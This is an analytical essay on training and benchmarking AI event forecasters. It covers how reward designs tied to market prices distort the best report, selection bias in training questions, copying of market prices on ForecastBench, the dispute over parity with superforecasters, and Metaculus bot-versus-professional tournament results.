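A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. If an event has a 15% chance, a forecast of 15% scores better than one of 10% by only 0.0025 Brier points on average. Its score is better by 0.0875 when the event happens and worse by 0.0125 when it doesn't. Detecting the average difference with reasonable confidence would take about 800 independent questions of this kind. Training can still work with several thousand questions because the same error, such as overestimating the chance of dramatic events, affects many of them.

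*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) tested the effect of this noise using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for how close it came to the correct answer. The other treated the correct answer as the percentage chance of a "yes", drew a yes or no at random with that chance, and scored the model against the result. The model got about 75% of answers right with the first reward and 65% with the second. A model rewarded only for using the right format got 67.5%, so the noisy reward seemed worse than not rewarding accuracy at all.

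That result is weaker than it looks, because Levy used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation and trained on only 512 examples. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted the division and said that it weakened the thesis's results on outcome-based training. Levy also trained models on real outcomes, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. Noise may have been the cause, as Levy suggests, but models of this size can learn despite noise, since a 14B model trained by Turtel and colleagues learned from 10,000 real outcomes. Levy had more success training on market prices, but that teaches a model to predict the price rather than the outcome.

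Repeating training questions creates a different risk, because the model can memorize the outcomes. The 14B model was trained on each question only once, because repetition had led to severe overfitting. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, reports a milder problem with two passes over 1,024 questions. On later questions, the Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B improved from 0.200 to 0.174 in the first pass, worsened to 0.193 halfway through the second, and finished at 0.171. Another model, GLM-5.3, improved from 0.205 to 0.159 in the first pass and to 0.153 in the second. Two passes therefore need not do lasting harm, but stopping Qwen's training halfway through the second would have lost most of the improvement.

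Adding more training questions doesn't help if their wording gives away the answers. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the work by Chandak and colleagues, reports that training on unfiltered questions generated from news articles made models worse at forecasting because they learned to exploit these clues.

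## What changes when the crowd's forecast enters the training reward?

In those training runs, the reward depended only on the model's forecast and the outcome. A developer who also has the market price can include it in the reward, perhaps to discourage wild forecasts or to encourage original ones. Most ways of doing this change which forecast gets the highest reward.

The table shows the best report for a model that estimates a 70% chance of an event, first when the crowd's forecast is 50% and then when it is 80%. As before, r is the model's report and q is the crowd's forecast.

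| Reward | Best report, crowd at 50% | Best report, crowd at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 70% | 70% |
| Brier margin over the crowd | 70% | 70% |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 50% | 80% |
| Brier score with an equal penalty for squared distance from the crowd | 60% | 75% |
| Brier margin multiplied by distance from the crowd | 77% | 67% |
| Fixed prize for a better Brier score than the crowd's | Anything above 50% | Anything above 80% |
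| Profit on one contract | Anything above 50% | Anything below 80% |
| Profit on 2(r − q) contracts at a constant price | 100% | 0% |
| Change in log wealth from a full Kelly bet | 70% | 70% |
| Brier score weighted by the crowd's own Brier score | 70% | 13% |

These figures assume that the model can see the crowd's forecast. Developers often hide that forecast during training, and the model then responds to what it would expect the forecast to be, given the evidence.

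### Subtracting the crowd's score

Subtracting the crowd's score leaves the best report at 70%, as with any difference score. In group-relative training, it also leaves every update unchanged. All the answers in a group concern the same question on the same date, so they have the same crowd score subtracted, and it cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

Suppose a model answers 60% and 80% in two attempts at the same question, and the event happens. The Brier rewards are −0.16 and −0.04, so the advantages are −0.06 and +0.06. The margins over a crowd forecast of 50% are +0.09 and +0.21, which give the same advantages. The advantages still match after dividing by the standard deviation, because subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change their spread. Ye and colleagues therefore lost nothing by training on the plain Brier score and using the margin over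 the crowd only to report results.

The crowd's score no longer cancels out if some responses earn a fixed reward instead of the margin over the crowd. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward of 1 minus the squared error, or 0.55 if it failed to submit a forecast. If a developer replaced the squared-error reward with the margin but kept the 0.55, the model would learn not to answer questions where the crowd forecast is 50%, because its margin on them can never exceed 0.25.

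Subtracting the crowd's score could help an algorithm that compares answers to different questions, because it removes some of the luck. If the crowd says 80%, the Brier reward for a 70% forecast differs by 0.40 between the two outcomes, while its margin over the crowd differs by only 0.20. Group-relative training already gets this benefit by subtracting the average reward of the group's answers to the same question.

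### Using the price as the label

A developer can also ignore the outcome and reward the model for matching the market price. A model that believes the probability is 70% but thinks the market price is 50% should then report 50%. The price is an appealing target because it is much less noisy than a yes-or-no outcome and is available before the question resolves.

Levy trained small Qwen models this way on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. Each model read a short AI-written summary of relevant news and gave a probability r. Its reward was the expected log score if the market price q were the true probability, q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), with the penalty capped at −5. Training made a single pass through the data, and Levy tested the models on the last 128 questions of that pass.

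| Forecaster | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | Not trained |

On average, the trained models matched prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Levy concludes that prices are better training labels than outcomes and make training orders of magnitude faster.

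The numbers don't establish that. Always answering 50% would score −0.693 under this reward, whatever the prices are. All three untrained Qwen models scored worse than that, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly better, so part of the improvement probably came from dropping confident wrong answers. Some of the rest could come from learning a typical price. If prices averaged 10%, for example, a model that always answered 10% would score −0.325, about as well as the trained models. Levy found that all three sizes leveled off in the same range and suggests that the short summaries limited them, but the same pattern would appear if all three had learned to give low answers. With longer summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more than the trained models.

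The scores also measure agreement with the market, so they cannot show whether these models would predict outcomes better than models trained on outcomes. Levy's unsuccessful outcome-based runs used different questions, from Manifold and Metaculus, and a Wikipedia tool instead of the news summaries. They also divided by the standard deviation, which does far more harm with outcomes than with prices. Each question's price is a fixed number, so the division changes the size of the update but not the forecast it favors. The comparison therefore favored prices. Levy's test with mathematics problems favored them too, because the label standing in for the price was exactly the true probability, while real prices have errors.

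### When prices beat outcomes

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, make a more careful case for market prices. They compare how well prices and outcomes from N similar events estimate an event's true probability. With only one event, the price is usually much closer to the true probability than the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. With many events, the outcomes average out to the true probability, but the prices may not. They therefore recommend training on prices for rare kinds of event, such as presidential elections, and on outcomes for kinds with many similar cases.

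The number of questions needed before outcomes become a better guide than prices depends on the errors that the prices share. If the true probability is 70%, the average of N independent outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/N. If the market is always 20 points too low on such questions, its squared error is 0.04, and outcomes become the better guide from the sixth question onward. If the market is only five points too low, it takes about 84 questions. Random errors that differ from one market to the next give outcomes no advantage, because they average out too, and an unbiased price is never noisier than the outcome.

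Xu et al. similarly write that the two sources "trade variance for bias." An outcome is authoritative, but it gives little information about which search or piece of reasoning helped. Prices can supply many targets before an event resolves, but they contain errors from thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also warn that it will be hard for a model trained only on prices to surpass the market. The model could still do better than an individual thin market, because learning the typical price for a given kind of evidence averages out random errors. However, it would also learn any mistake traders make consistently.

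A later price is a compromise between the two. For a December forecast of whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June, the label could be the market price in February, after early tests. That price reflects what happened after the forecast but is less noisy than the final outcome. It also lets developers train on questions that are still open. Where no market exists, Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own later forecast, though this only works if that forecast is reasonably accurate.

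### Rewards for agreeing with the crowd

Lee and colleagues propose combining the two sources, for instance by rewarding accuracy and adding a penalty for distance from the market. Suppose the reward is

−(r − y)² − λ(r − q)²,

where y is the outcome and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The best report for a belief of p is (p + λq)/(1 + λ). With equal weights (λ = 1), a model that believes 70% when the crowd says 50% should report 60%, which is herding. Lee and colleagues' own version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty. Combined with a log-score reward, it also gives 60% at equal weights if the divergence is measured from the price to the model's forecast.

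The squared penalty has the same effect as training on a label halfway between the outcome and the crowd's price. With the crowd at 50%, a "yes" becomes 75% and a "no" becomes 25%. This halves the random spread of the labels but also moves the target halfway to the crowd's price. If the crowd is wrong by 20 points, then after about 16 similar questions, plain outcomes give a better estimate than these mixed labels.

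A report of 60% could still be more accurate than one of 70%, if the model formed its belief without the price and the traders had information it lacked. But a fixed penalty gives the crowd the same weight on every question, whether or not the traders have more information. Lee and colleagues would lower the weight for markets with few participants, which helps. They also suggest giving the model the price as an input. If the reward is then a plain proper score, the model can learn from outcomes how much weight to give the price, and reporting its belief maximizes its expected score.

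### Rewards for disagreeing

A developer who wants original forecasts might multiply the Brier margin by the distance between the model's forecast and the crowd's, so that a successful forecast gets a larger reward the further it is from the crowd's. This also rewards the model for exaggerating its disagreement.

Let d be the distance from the crowd's forecast to the model's belief, and x the distance the model moves its report in that direction. Its expected Brier margin is 2dx − x², so its expected reward is

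x(2dx − x²) = 2dx² − x³.

The expected reward is highest when x = 4d/3, so the model does best by overshooting its belief by a third of its disagreement with the crowd. With a belief of 70% and a crowd forecast of 50%, the best report is 76.7%, which raises the expected reward from 0.0080 to 0.0095. The extra reward comes entirely from the multiplier and doesn't indicate better forecasting. If the belief is still 70% but the crowd forecast is 80%, the best report is 66.7%, so this contrarian distortion can also make a forecast less extreme.

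The problem disappears if the model's report cannot change the multiplier. For example, a developer could base each question's multiplier on the distance between the price and an older model's forecast. Training would then concentrate on questions where those two differ most, but the model would still do best by reporting what it believes.

### Paying profit

Betting profit has the same weaknesses whether it is used as a training reward or as a test of accuracy. Profit on one contract rewards the forecaster only for choosing the right side of the price, and profit on 2(r − q) contracts at a constant price rewards it for exaggerating.

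Rewarding the agent with the change in its log wealth avoids both problems. *KellyBench* (2026), an environment in which agents bet on a season of matches at bookmakers' odds, gives this reward after each matchday. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth, so the best strategy is to bet by Kelly's rule with honest probabilities. But because the agent chooses its own stakes, a bad result could come from poor betting rather than poor forecasts.

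### Training on questions the crowd got wrong

A developer may leave the score unchanged but train mainly on questions where the crowd was wrong, because a model could add the most there. This selects questions by their outcomes. Suppose a well-calibrated market puts 100 events at 80%, and 20 of them don't happen. If the developer keeps only the crowd's mistakes, those 20 are the whole training set, and the model learns that events the market puts at 80% never happen.

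Weighting each question by the crowd's Brier score is gentler, but the weight still depends on the outcome. At a price of 80%, the weight is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A model that believes the probability is 70% would maximize its expected reward by reporting 13%, and one that agrees with the crowd's 80% would do so by reporting 20%.

Forecasters of extreme events face the same problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if people judge forecasts only when an extreme event occurred, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate the chance of one.

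A mild version of this selection occurs in *Forecast-Dojo*, which supplied the training questions for Ye and colleagues. One filter removes events if the market's average log loss on the actual outcome was below 0.05, a typical probability above 95%. An event that the market puts at 97% for most of its life is therefore removed if it happens but can stay if it doesn't. Another filter favors events where the price moved toward the eventual outcome. Together, the filters removed 188 of 1,965 candidate training events and 45 of 423 test events, so the effect on training is probably small. The test scores wouldn't show it, though, because the test events went through the same filters.

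Lee and colleagues suggest training on a later price when it is close to 0 or 1 and sufficiently different from the original one, which could introduce the same bias. With a minimum difference of 30 points, for example, an event that started at 20% would be left out if its price fell to 3% but included if it rose to 97%, so the training set would contain only the surprises.

A developer can safely select uncertain questions by their market price on the forecast date. Afifi and colleagues kept questions priced between 10% and 90%, regardless of how they later resolved. If the market is calibrated, about 80% of the kept questions priced at 80% still resolve "yes." Their trained model, which never saw the price, had a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 test questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.189 for the crowd. The lead over Opus is tiny, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25,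 slightly better than either model, though they present the result as beating the frontier models.

### What developers have tried

No published experiment appears to have compared training an AI forecaster on a plain proper score with training it on its margin over the market, betting profit or rank. Turtel and colleagues compared five rewards directly, but all five were absolute scores. The comparison between the designs in the table therefore rests on theory. The missing experiment hardly matters for the plain margin, because group-relative training would produce the same updates as it would with the proper score. For the other designs, an experiment could show how far a real model moves toward the distorted report before training ends.

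Benchmarks often report a forecaster's margin over the market. *Foresight Arena* (2026), for example, ranks agents by an Alpha Score, which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. The benchmark's description calls this a strictly harder criterion than the Brier score. It is hard to match the market and so reach an Alpha Score of zero, but using the Alpha Score as a training reward would teach a model nothing beyond what the Brier score would.

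The closest examples of training on profit come from finance, but their models choose trades or labels instead of probabilities. *Trading-R1* (2025) describes a model that picks one of five actions, from "strong sell" to "strong buy," and is rewarded based on the stock's return minus the market's. Subtracting the market's return does change the best answer, because the model is now predicting how the stock will perform relative to the market. A model that expects a stock to rise by 2% while the market rises by 10% should sell.

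*FinSMART* (2026) trains a model to label the sentiment of financial news, using a trading reward. It treats the size of a market reward as a weak signal, so it uses GRPO's normalization to make the model learn from how its answers rank. As with forecasts, this can favor frequent small wins over a higher average reward.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) reports the closest experiment with event probabilities. The researchers generated 16 candidate forecasts per question and fine-tuned a model on those with a better Brier score than the crowd's. This filter treats all forecasts that beat the crowd the same, regardless of margin. If the crowd says 50% and the event happens, forecasts of 55% and 99% both pass, so the filter doesn't discourage the more extreme one.

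The researchers recognized that this could make the model overconfident. They therefore discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast, leaving 13,253 of 73,632 examples. These corrections push the model toward herding instead, because every forecast it learned to imitate was within 7.5 points of the crowd's, however strong the evidence against the crowd.

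## Can a benchmark tell an independent forecast from a copied one?

A benchmark can only partly tell an independent forecast from a copied one. It can show that a forecaster did better than a copy of the market price would have and, with enough questions, that a group of forecasters had information the price didn't reflect. It usually can't show where a particular forecast came from.

A model can copy a crowd forecast that reaches it through its prompt, its search results or its training data. Paleka and colleagues call this piggybacking on human forecasts. For example, in May 2023 people on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, began betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025, and they explained their reasoning in public. A model that matches the crowd on that question may have copied its forecast from the market page.

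### How ForecastBench scores market questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and data series such as stock prices or counts of riots. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A forecaster's overall score is the plain average of its scores on the two halves.

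Each market question comes with the market's price from the day the institute built the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. Entrants on the tournament leaderboard see this price in the prompt. They can also use search tools, so they could look up a newer one. Models on the baseline leaderboard get neither the price nor the tools.

On the tournament leaderboard, a forecaster's difficulty-adjusted score on these questions is its average Brier difference from the market price on the due date, plus the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. ForecastBench converts this total into the Brier Index. In August 2026, the superforecasters' average difference was −0.0173 and the pool average was 0.0769, so their index was

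100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6.

The index's reward for rounding forecasts to 0% or 100% shrinks quickly as questions are added. Kučinskas and colleagues calculated that with ten independent questions, each with a 70% chance, a forecaster maximizes the expected index by reporting a probability very close to 70%.

The institute tested its difficulty adjustment in a simulation, where the true ranking of the forecasters is known. Dominus gives the correlation between each scoring method's ranking and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

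| Scoring method | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score (absolute version) | 0.78 |
| Standard Brier score | 0.64 |

This supports the adjustment as a way to rank forecasters by accuracy, but it has no bearing on copying.

### The score for copying the price

ForecastBench subtracts the market's own score, so anyone can calculate what a forecaster who copied the market would get. Submitting the due-date price on every question gives a difference of zero and an index of 72.26. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767 on the 3,175 questions where both prices are known. Adjusting for this lower accuracy, Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted the price in the prompt would score 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard,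 204 scored no higher than that.

The institute's own models also scored lower than they would have by repeating the market price, even when they were given it. ForecastBench runs them twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Staying this close to the market price made it the best language model on market questions in October 2025, ahead of several newer ones.

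A high correlation with the market price doesn't by itself prove copying. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, including 9 above 0.99. But about half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will agree with the market on most of those.

Dominus also tested whether each entry's average difference from the market was larger than luck would explain, using the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. With that many tests, some differences would appear significant by chance, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

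The adjusted scores compare forecasters with the due-date price, which was ten days newer than the price they saw. Dominus incorrectly describes this as a comparison with the earlier price. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would score, on average, about 0.008 Brier points worse than the due-date price, and with enough questions it could be among the 442. The due-date price is a fair standard for a system that can search the web, but a harsh one for a model that has only its prompt.

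A system from the company Cassi AI and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the market, with leads of 0.0220 and 0.0173. Both would pass an uncorrected test (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That seems right for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, which was singled out because it already topped a leaderboard built on much of the same data.

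### The parity dispute

Both entries were central to an argument that began in July 2026 with the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. Its one-sided tests of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The institute considered this important because market questions often need judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions suit a model that can look up a lot of data.

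"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal." A p-value of 0.14 means that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least this large about one time in seven, so a real difference is still quite possible. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) takes "parity" to mean only "indistinguishable," although he works with an AI forecasting company. The institute warned that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that its extrapolation from them grows less reliable over time.

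Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*, objecting to the human baseline, the choice of questions and the institute's silence about copying.

The baseline comes from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites research in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment had also complained in April that each question got an average of about eight forecasters, while its own basic projects use at least 16. If these complaints are right, ForecastBench understates what superforecasters can do, though the institute's finding about this median could still be correct.

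That median also rests on very little data. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, and these questions carry half the weight of the overall score. New AI entries also keep arriving, and one survey respondent in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that with enough attempts, some system will eventually pass a fixed mark by chance.

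The humans and the current AI systems also answered different questions. Entrants tend to do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions would make an entrant look better. Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' questions to correct for this, and their difference from the market barely changed, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Markets might still have become harder to beat since 2024, and reweighting by price wouldn't reveal that.

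Some of the numbers in the dispute are not comparable because ForecastBench adds a pool average to everyone's score, and that average changes as questions resolve. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed and their difference from the market was still −0.0173. The index fell because the pool average had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved. The pool average also affects ratios. Good Judgment calculated from the April figures that the AI system's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's pool average and the same differences from the market, it would have been 33% larger.

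Good Judgment says nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or just combine market prices. It cites the 0.994 correlation, but that figure is for GPT-4.5, not the top systems of 2026. It also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did only as well as the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Superforecasters, by contrast, gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but that one forecast beat the market's by less than 0.01 Brier points.

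Cassi's index of 76.6 is more than four points above what the due-date price would have scored, so copying a single price cannot explain it, but combining prices might. For example, a system could improve on Manifold's play-money price by finding a real-money market on the same event. An earlier Cassi entry was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj," which suggests some adjustment for the crowd's forecast, though a name is weak evidence. The institute says the current system searches for evidence and combines several models' forecasts.

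Copying is an even weaker explanation for the results on dataset questions, which have no market price to copy. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. Good Judgment objects to them for a different reason, which is that developers now know the templates and can train for them, whereas the superforecasters answered without preparation.

Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's finding that professional forecasters beat AI systems by a large margin, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap is 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. New human forecasts would make the comparison rely less on extrapolation, but they wouldn't settle the argument about copying if the AI systems can still see the prices.

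### What a forecast adds to the price

Vaticinus Research tried to measure directly what forecasters know that the market doesn't. The method starts with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, that predicts each outcome from the market price alone. It then adds the forecaster's probability as a second input and fits the model again. The contribution beyond the price is

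(log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price only) / N,

where N is the number of questions. In other words, it is the average improvement in the log score of the fitted predictions.

Suppose the market says 50% on 100 questions. A forecaster says 70% on half of them and 30% on the rest, and the events happen at exactly those rates. The forecaster's average log score is −0.611, compared with −0.693 for the market, so the forecaster adds 0.082 nats per question, while one who copied the price would add nothing.

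This measure ignores calibration. If the same forecaster had said 99% and 1%, its Brier score would have been 0.294, worse than the market's 0.25, but its contribution would still be 0.082 because the regression shrinks the forecasts back to 70% and 30%. Even a forecaster whose forecasts were reliably in the wrong direction would get full credit, since the regression can give them a negative weight. Contribution would therefore make a bad training reward, and Vaticinus Research recommends reporting it alongside the Brier score.

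Adding a useless forecast also improves the fit a little by chance. The average improvement is 1/(2N) nats for N questions, or 0.002 with 250 questions and 0.018 with 28. Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount, which matters because each superforecaster answered far fewer questions than the models did.

After the correction, frontier models contributed about 0.001 nats per forecast across 25 rounds and 370,972 forecasts. In the example above, a forecaster would contribute that much by correctly moving the market's 50% to about 52% on half the questions and 48% on the rest. Newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters contributed about 0.09 nats, slightly more than the forecaster in the example.

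The human figure comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 questions, all in the July 2024 round. On the same questions, the models of the time contributed −0.003 nats after the correction. The gap between humans and models was 0.087 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true advantage could be negligible or twice the estimate. Some of the human advantage might also come from correcting known biases in market prices, such as overpriced long shots, which takes no special knowledge of the events. The round is decent evidence that forecasters can add something to these prices, but it can't establish a precise ratio between humans and models.

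The near-zero result for models mostly describes models that ForecastBench ran with fixed prompts, not agents that do their own research. Systems from outside teams contributed more, about 0.004 nats, but nearly all of that depended on one good round.

Vaticinus Research compared 46 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompt included the price. Including it improved the Brier score by a median of 0.033, but the models' contribution was close to zero either way. This means the models had little insight of their own to give up when they saw the price.

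Contribution is too noisy to rank individual forecasters. When Vaticinus Research randomly split the questions in half and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings correlated at only 0.09 on average, compared with 0.87 for Brier scores. The measure works for large groups of forecasts, but a leaderboard could not yet use it to show that a particular entry is independent.

### Three remedies

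Publishing the copier's score is the easiest remedy, and the one Dominus recommends. One extra line on the leaderboard would show readers that three quarters of the entries had not beaten the price in their prompts. But a system can beat the copier's 70.93 just by fetching a newer price, which adds 1.33 points. A second line at 72.26 would account for that. Both lines would need updating as the question pool changes.

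Hiding the price tests how well a forecaster does without a market. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites in their search environment and filtered out pages that revealed later events. When models could see the price, they all moved toward the crowd, with Brier scores between 0.186 and 0.215 against the crowd's 0.189. When the price was hidden, the frontier models' scores worsened by 0.055 to 0.075, but those of Afifi and colleagues' smaller trained model worsened by only about 0.04. Hiding the price can therefore reverse a ranking. Without it, the trained model led Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.002. If both models regained what they had lost, Opus would lead by more than 0.01.

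In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) restrict the evidence further, letting models read only Reddit posts from before the forecast date. They score each forecast against both the outcome and the market price on that date. The archive never changes, so a model can't look up a live price, although an old post might still mention the odds.

An organizer can hide the market price only by controlling what forecasters read. ForecastBench can withhold it from its own models but not from outside teams with web access, and the institute expects agents to start finding the relevant markets on their own. Hiding the price also prevents forecasters from using a busy market when one exists, which a good forecaster should do because the price is some of the best evidence available.

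Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ask instead whether combining a forecast with the market price gives a more accurate prediction than the price alone. On a set of heavily traded markets, their system had a Brier score of 0.1258, worse than the market's 0.1106, but a mixture of the two scored better than either.

The algebra explains how a less accurate forecaster can help. If a mixture gives weight w to the forecast and 1 − w to the price, its average Brier score is

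w × forecast's score + (1 − w) × price's score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average squared distance between forecast and price. A small weight on the forecast helps whenever D is larger than the forecast's Brier deficit. The AIA system's deficit was 0.0152, so for the mixture to win, its forecasts had to be typically more than 12 points from the price.

A copier has a D of zero, so mixing its forecast with the price leaves the price unchanged. Adding random noise to the copied price doesn't help, because on average the noise raises D and the deficit by the same amount. The mixture test can therefore expose a noisy copy whose correlation with the price might make it look independent. The organizer has to set the weight before the outcomes are known, because a weight chosen afterward will almost always make the forecast look useful.

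The AIA system also did well when it could see the price, scoring 0.075 on questions from the original ForecastBench study, compared with 0.096 for the price. The best model in that study scored 0.109 and would have done better by copying the price in its prompt. But the AIA system forecast these questions after they had resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a roundup of eleven analyses, argues against trusting claims of superforecaster parity from such tests because later information can leak in. Paleka and colleagues found that even date-restricted web searches return pages containing later facts.

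### Gambling on correlated questions

A forecast can also be far from the price because the forecaster is gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 forecasting many political and economic events of 2025. Most of them depend partly on who wins the US presidential election. An honest forecaster works out each probability under both winners and averages them. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if the result were known. If the guess is right, the gambler does very well on dozens of questions, but all of that success comes from one guess.

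They work through a simpler version with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether every flip in a series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. One gambler forecasts two-thirds on every flip, another forecasts one-third, and the honest forecaster forecasts 50%. The three forecasters' expected log scores per flip are as follows.

| Forecaster | Flips favor heads | Flips favor tails | Average |
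|---|---|---|---|
| Always two-thirds | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always one-third | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Honest, always 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A proper score gives the honest forecaster the best expected score, but over a long series of flips, one of the gamblers almost certainly finishes first. Adding more questions makes this problem worse, because their outcomes all depend on the same hidden cause.

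This can happen even if nobody gambles on purpose. If a benchmark tests hundreds of models with different biases, some will be biased toward the actual outcome of the year's big event, and the winner will look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make such consistent bets, since their answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

Subtracting the market's score doesn't remove the effect of luck. If the market also says 50% in the coin example, the lucky gambler beats it by about 0.06 nats on every flip. A correct guess about the election could likewise look like a large contribution beyond the price. The confidence intervals from Dominus and Vaticinus Research don't fully account for this, because both resample questions as if they were independent. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in a single round, so their results are especially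 vulnerable to this problem.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecast dates as well as new resolution dates. If only the resolution dates changed, every period could still depend on the same election. An AI system that competes in ForecastBench for a year gets something close to this test, but the superforecasters would need to take part in at least one more round to get it too.

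## What have tournaments between AI and human forecasters shown?

ForecastBench can't stop outside teams from looking up market prices. Metaculus reduces copying in its own tournaments by paying people to forecast in private. The tournament series began in July 2024 as AI Benchmarking and is now called FutureEval. The best AI forecasters were clearly behind a team of professionals at first, but are now statistically indistinguishable from it.

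### How the bot tournaments work

Anyone can enter an AI forecaster, or bot. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part, 111 from outside developers and the rest run by Metaculus, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. They answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed 90 minutes later. The outside developers competed for $50,000.

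Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros and chooses for their track records, answered a random third of these questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts or discussion. When it set up the series, Metaculus also favored questions with no counterpart on other sites, because a bot that copied a crowd forecast "would do extremely well, while not being able to reason." A bot can still find markets on related events, so these measures limit copying but don't rule it out.

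Metaculus ranks the bots by spot Peer score, which is the Peer score for the forecast in place when the question closes. To compare bots with Pros, it combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and calculates a head-to-head score. This is a Peer score with only two entrants:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 75%, the bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it does not. Metaculus picks the ten bots for the team by their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto the team by being lucky on the questions used for the comparison.

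### Results against the professionals

| Season | Bot team's average score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.0 |

The summer interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. To give the scores a sense of scale, suppose every event has a 50% chance and the Pros always forecast 50%. A bot that randomly answered 21% or 79% would average about −20, while one that randomly answered 46% or 54% would average about −0.3.

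The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is too large to attribute to chance, and Metaculus chose the bot team the same way both times. The 2024 results are harder to compare with later ones. In Q4 2024 the bot team was a single bot, and Metaculus gave the Pros slightly harder questions than the bots got on their own. The change from spring to summer 2026 is well within chance (p = 0.784). The latest results do not establish that the teams are equal, because the summer data are compatible with a true gap of six points in either direction.

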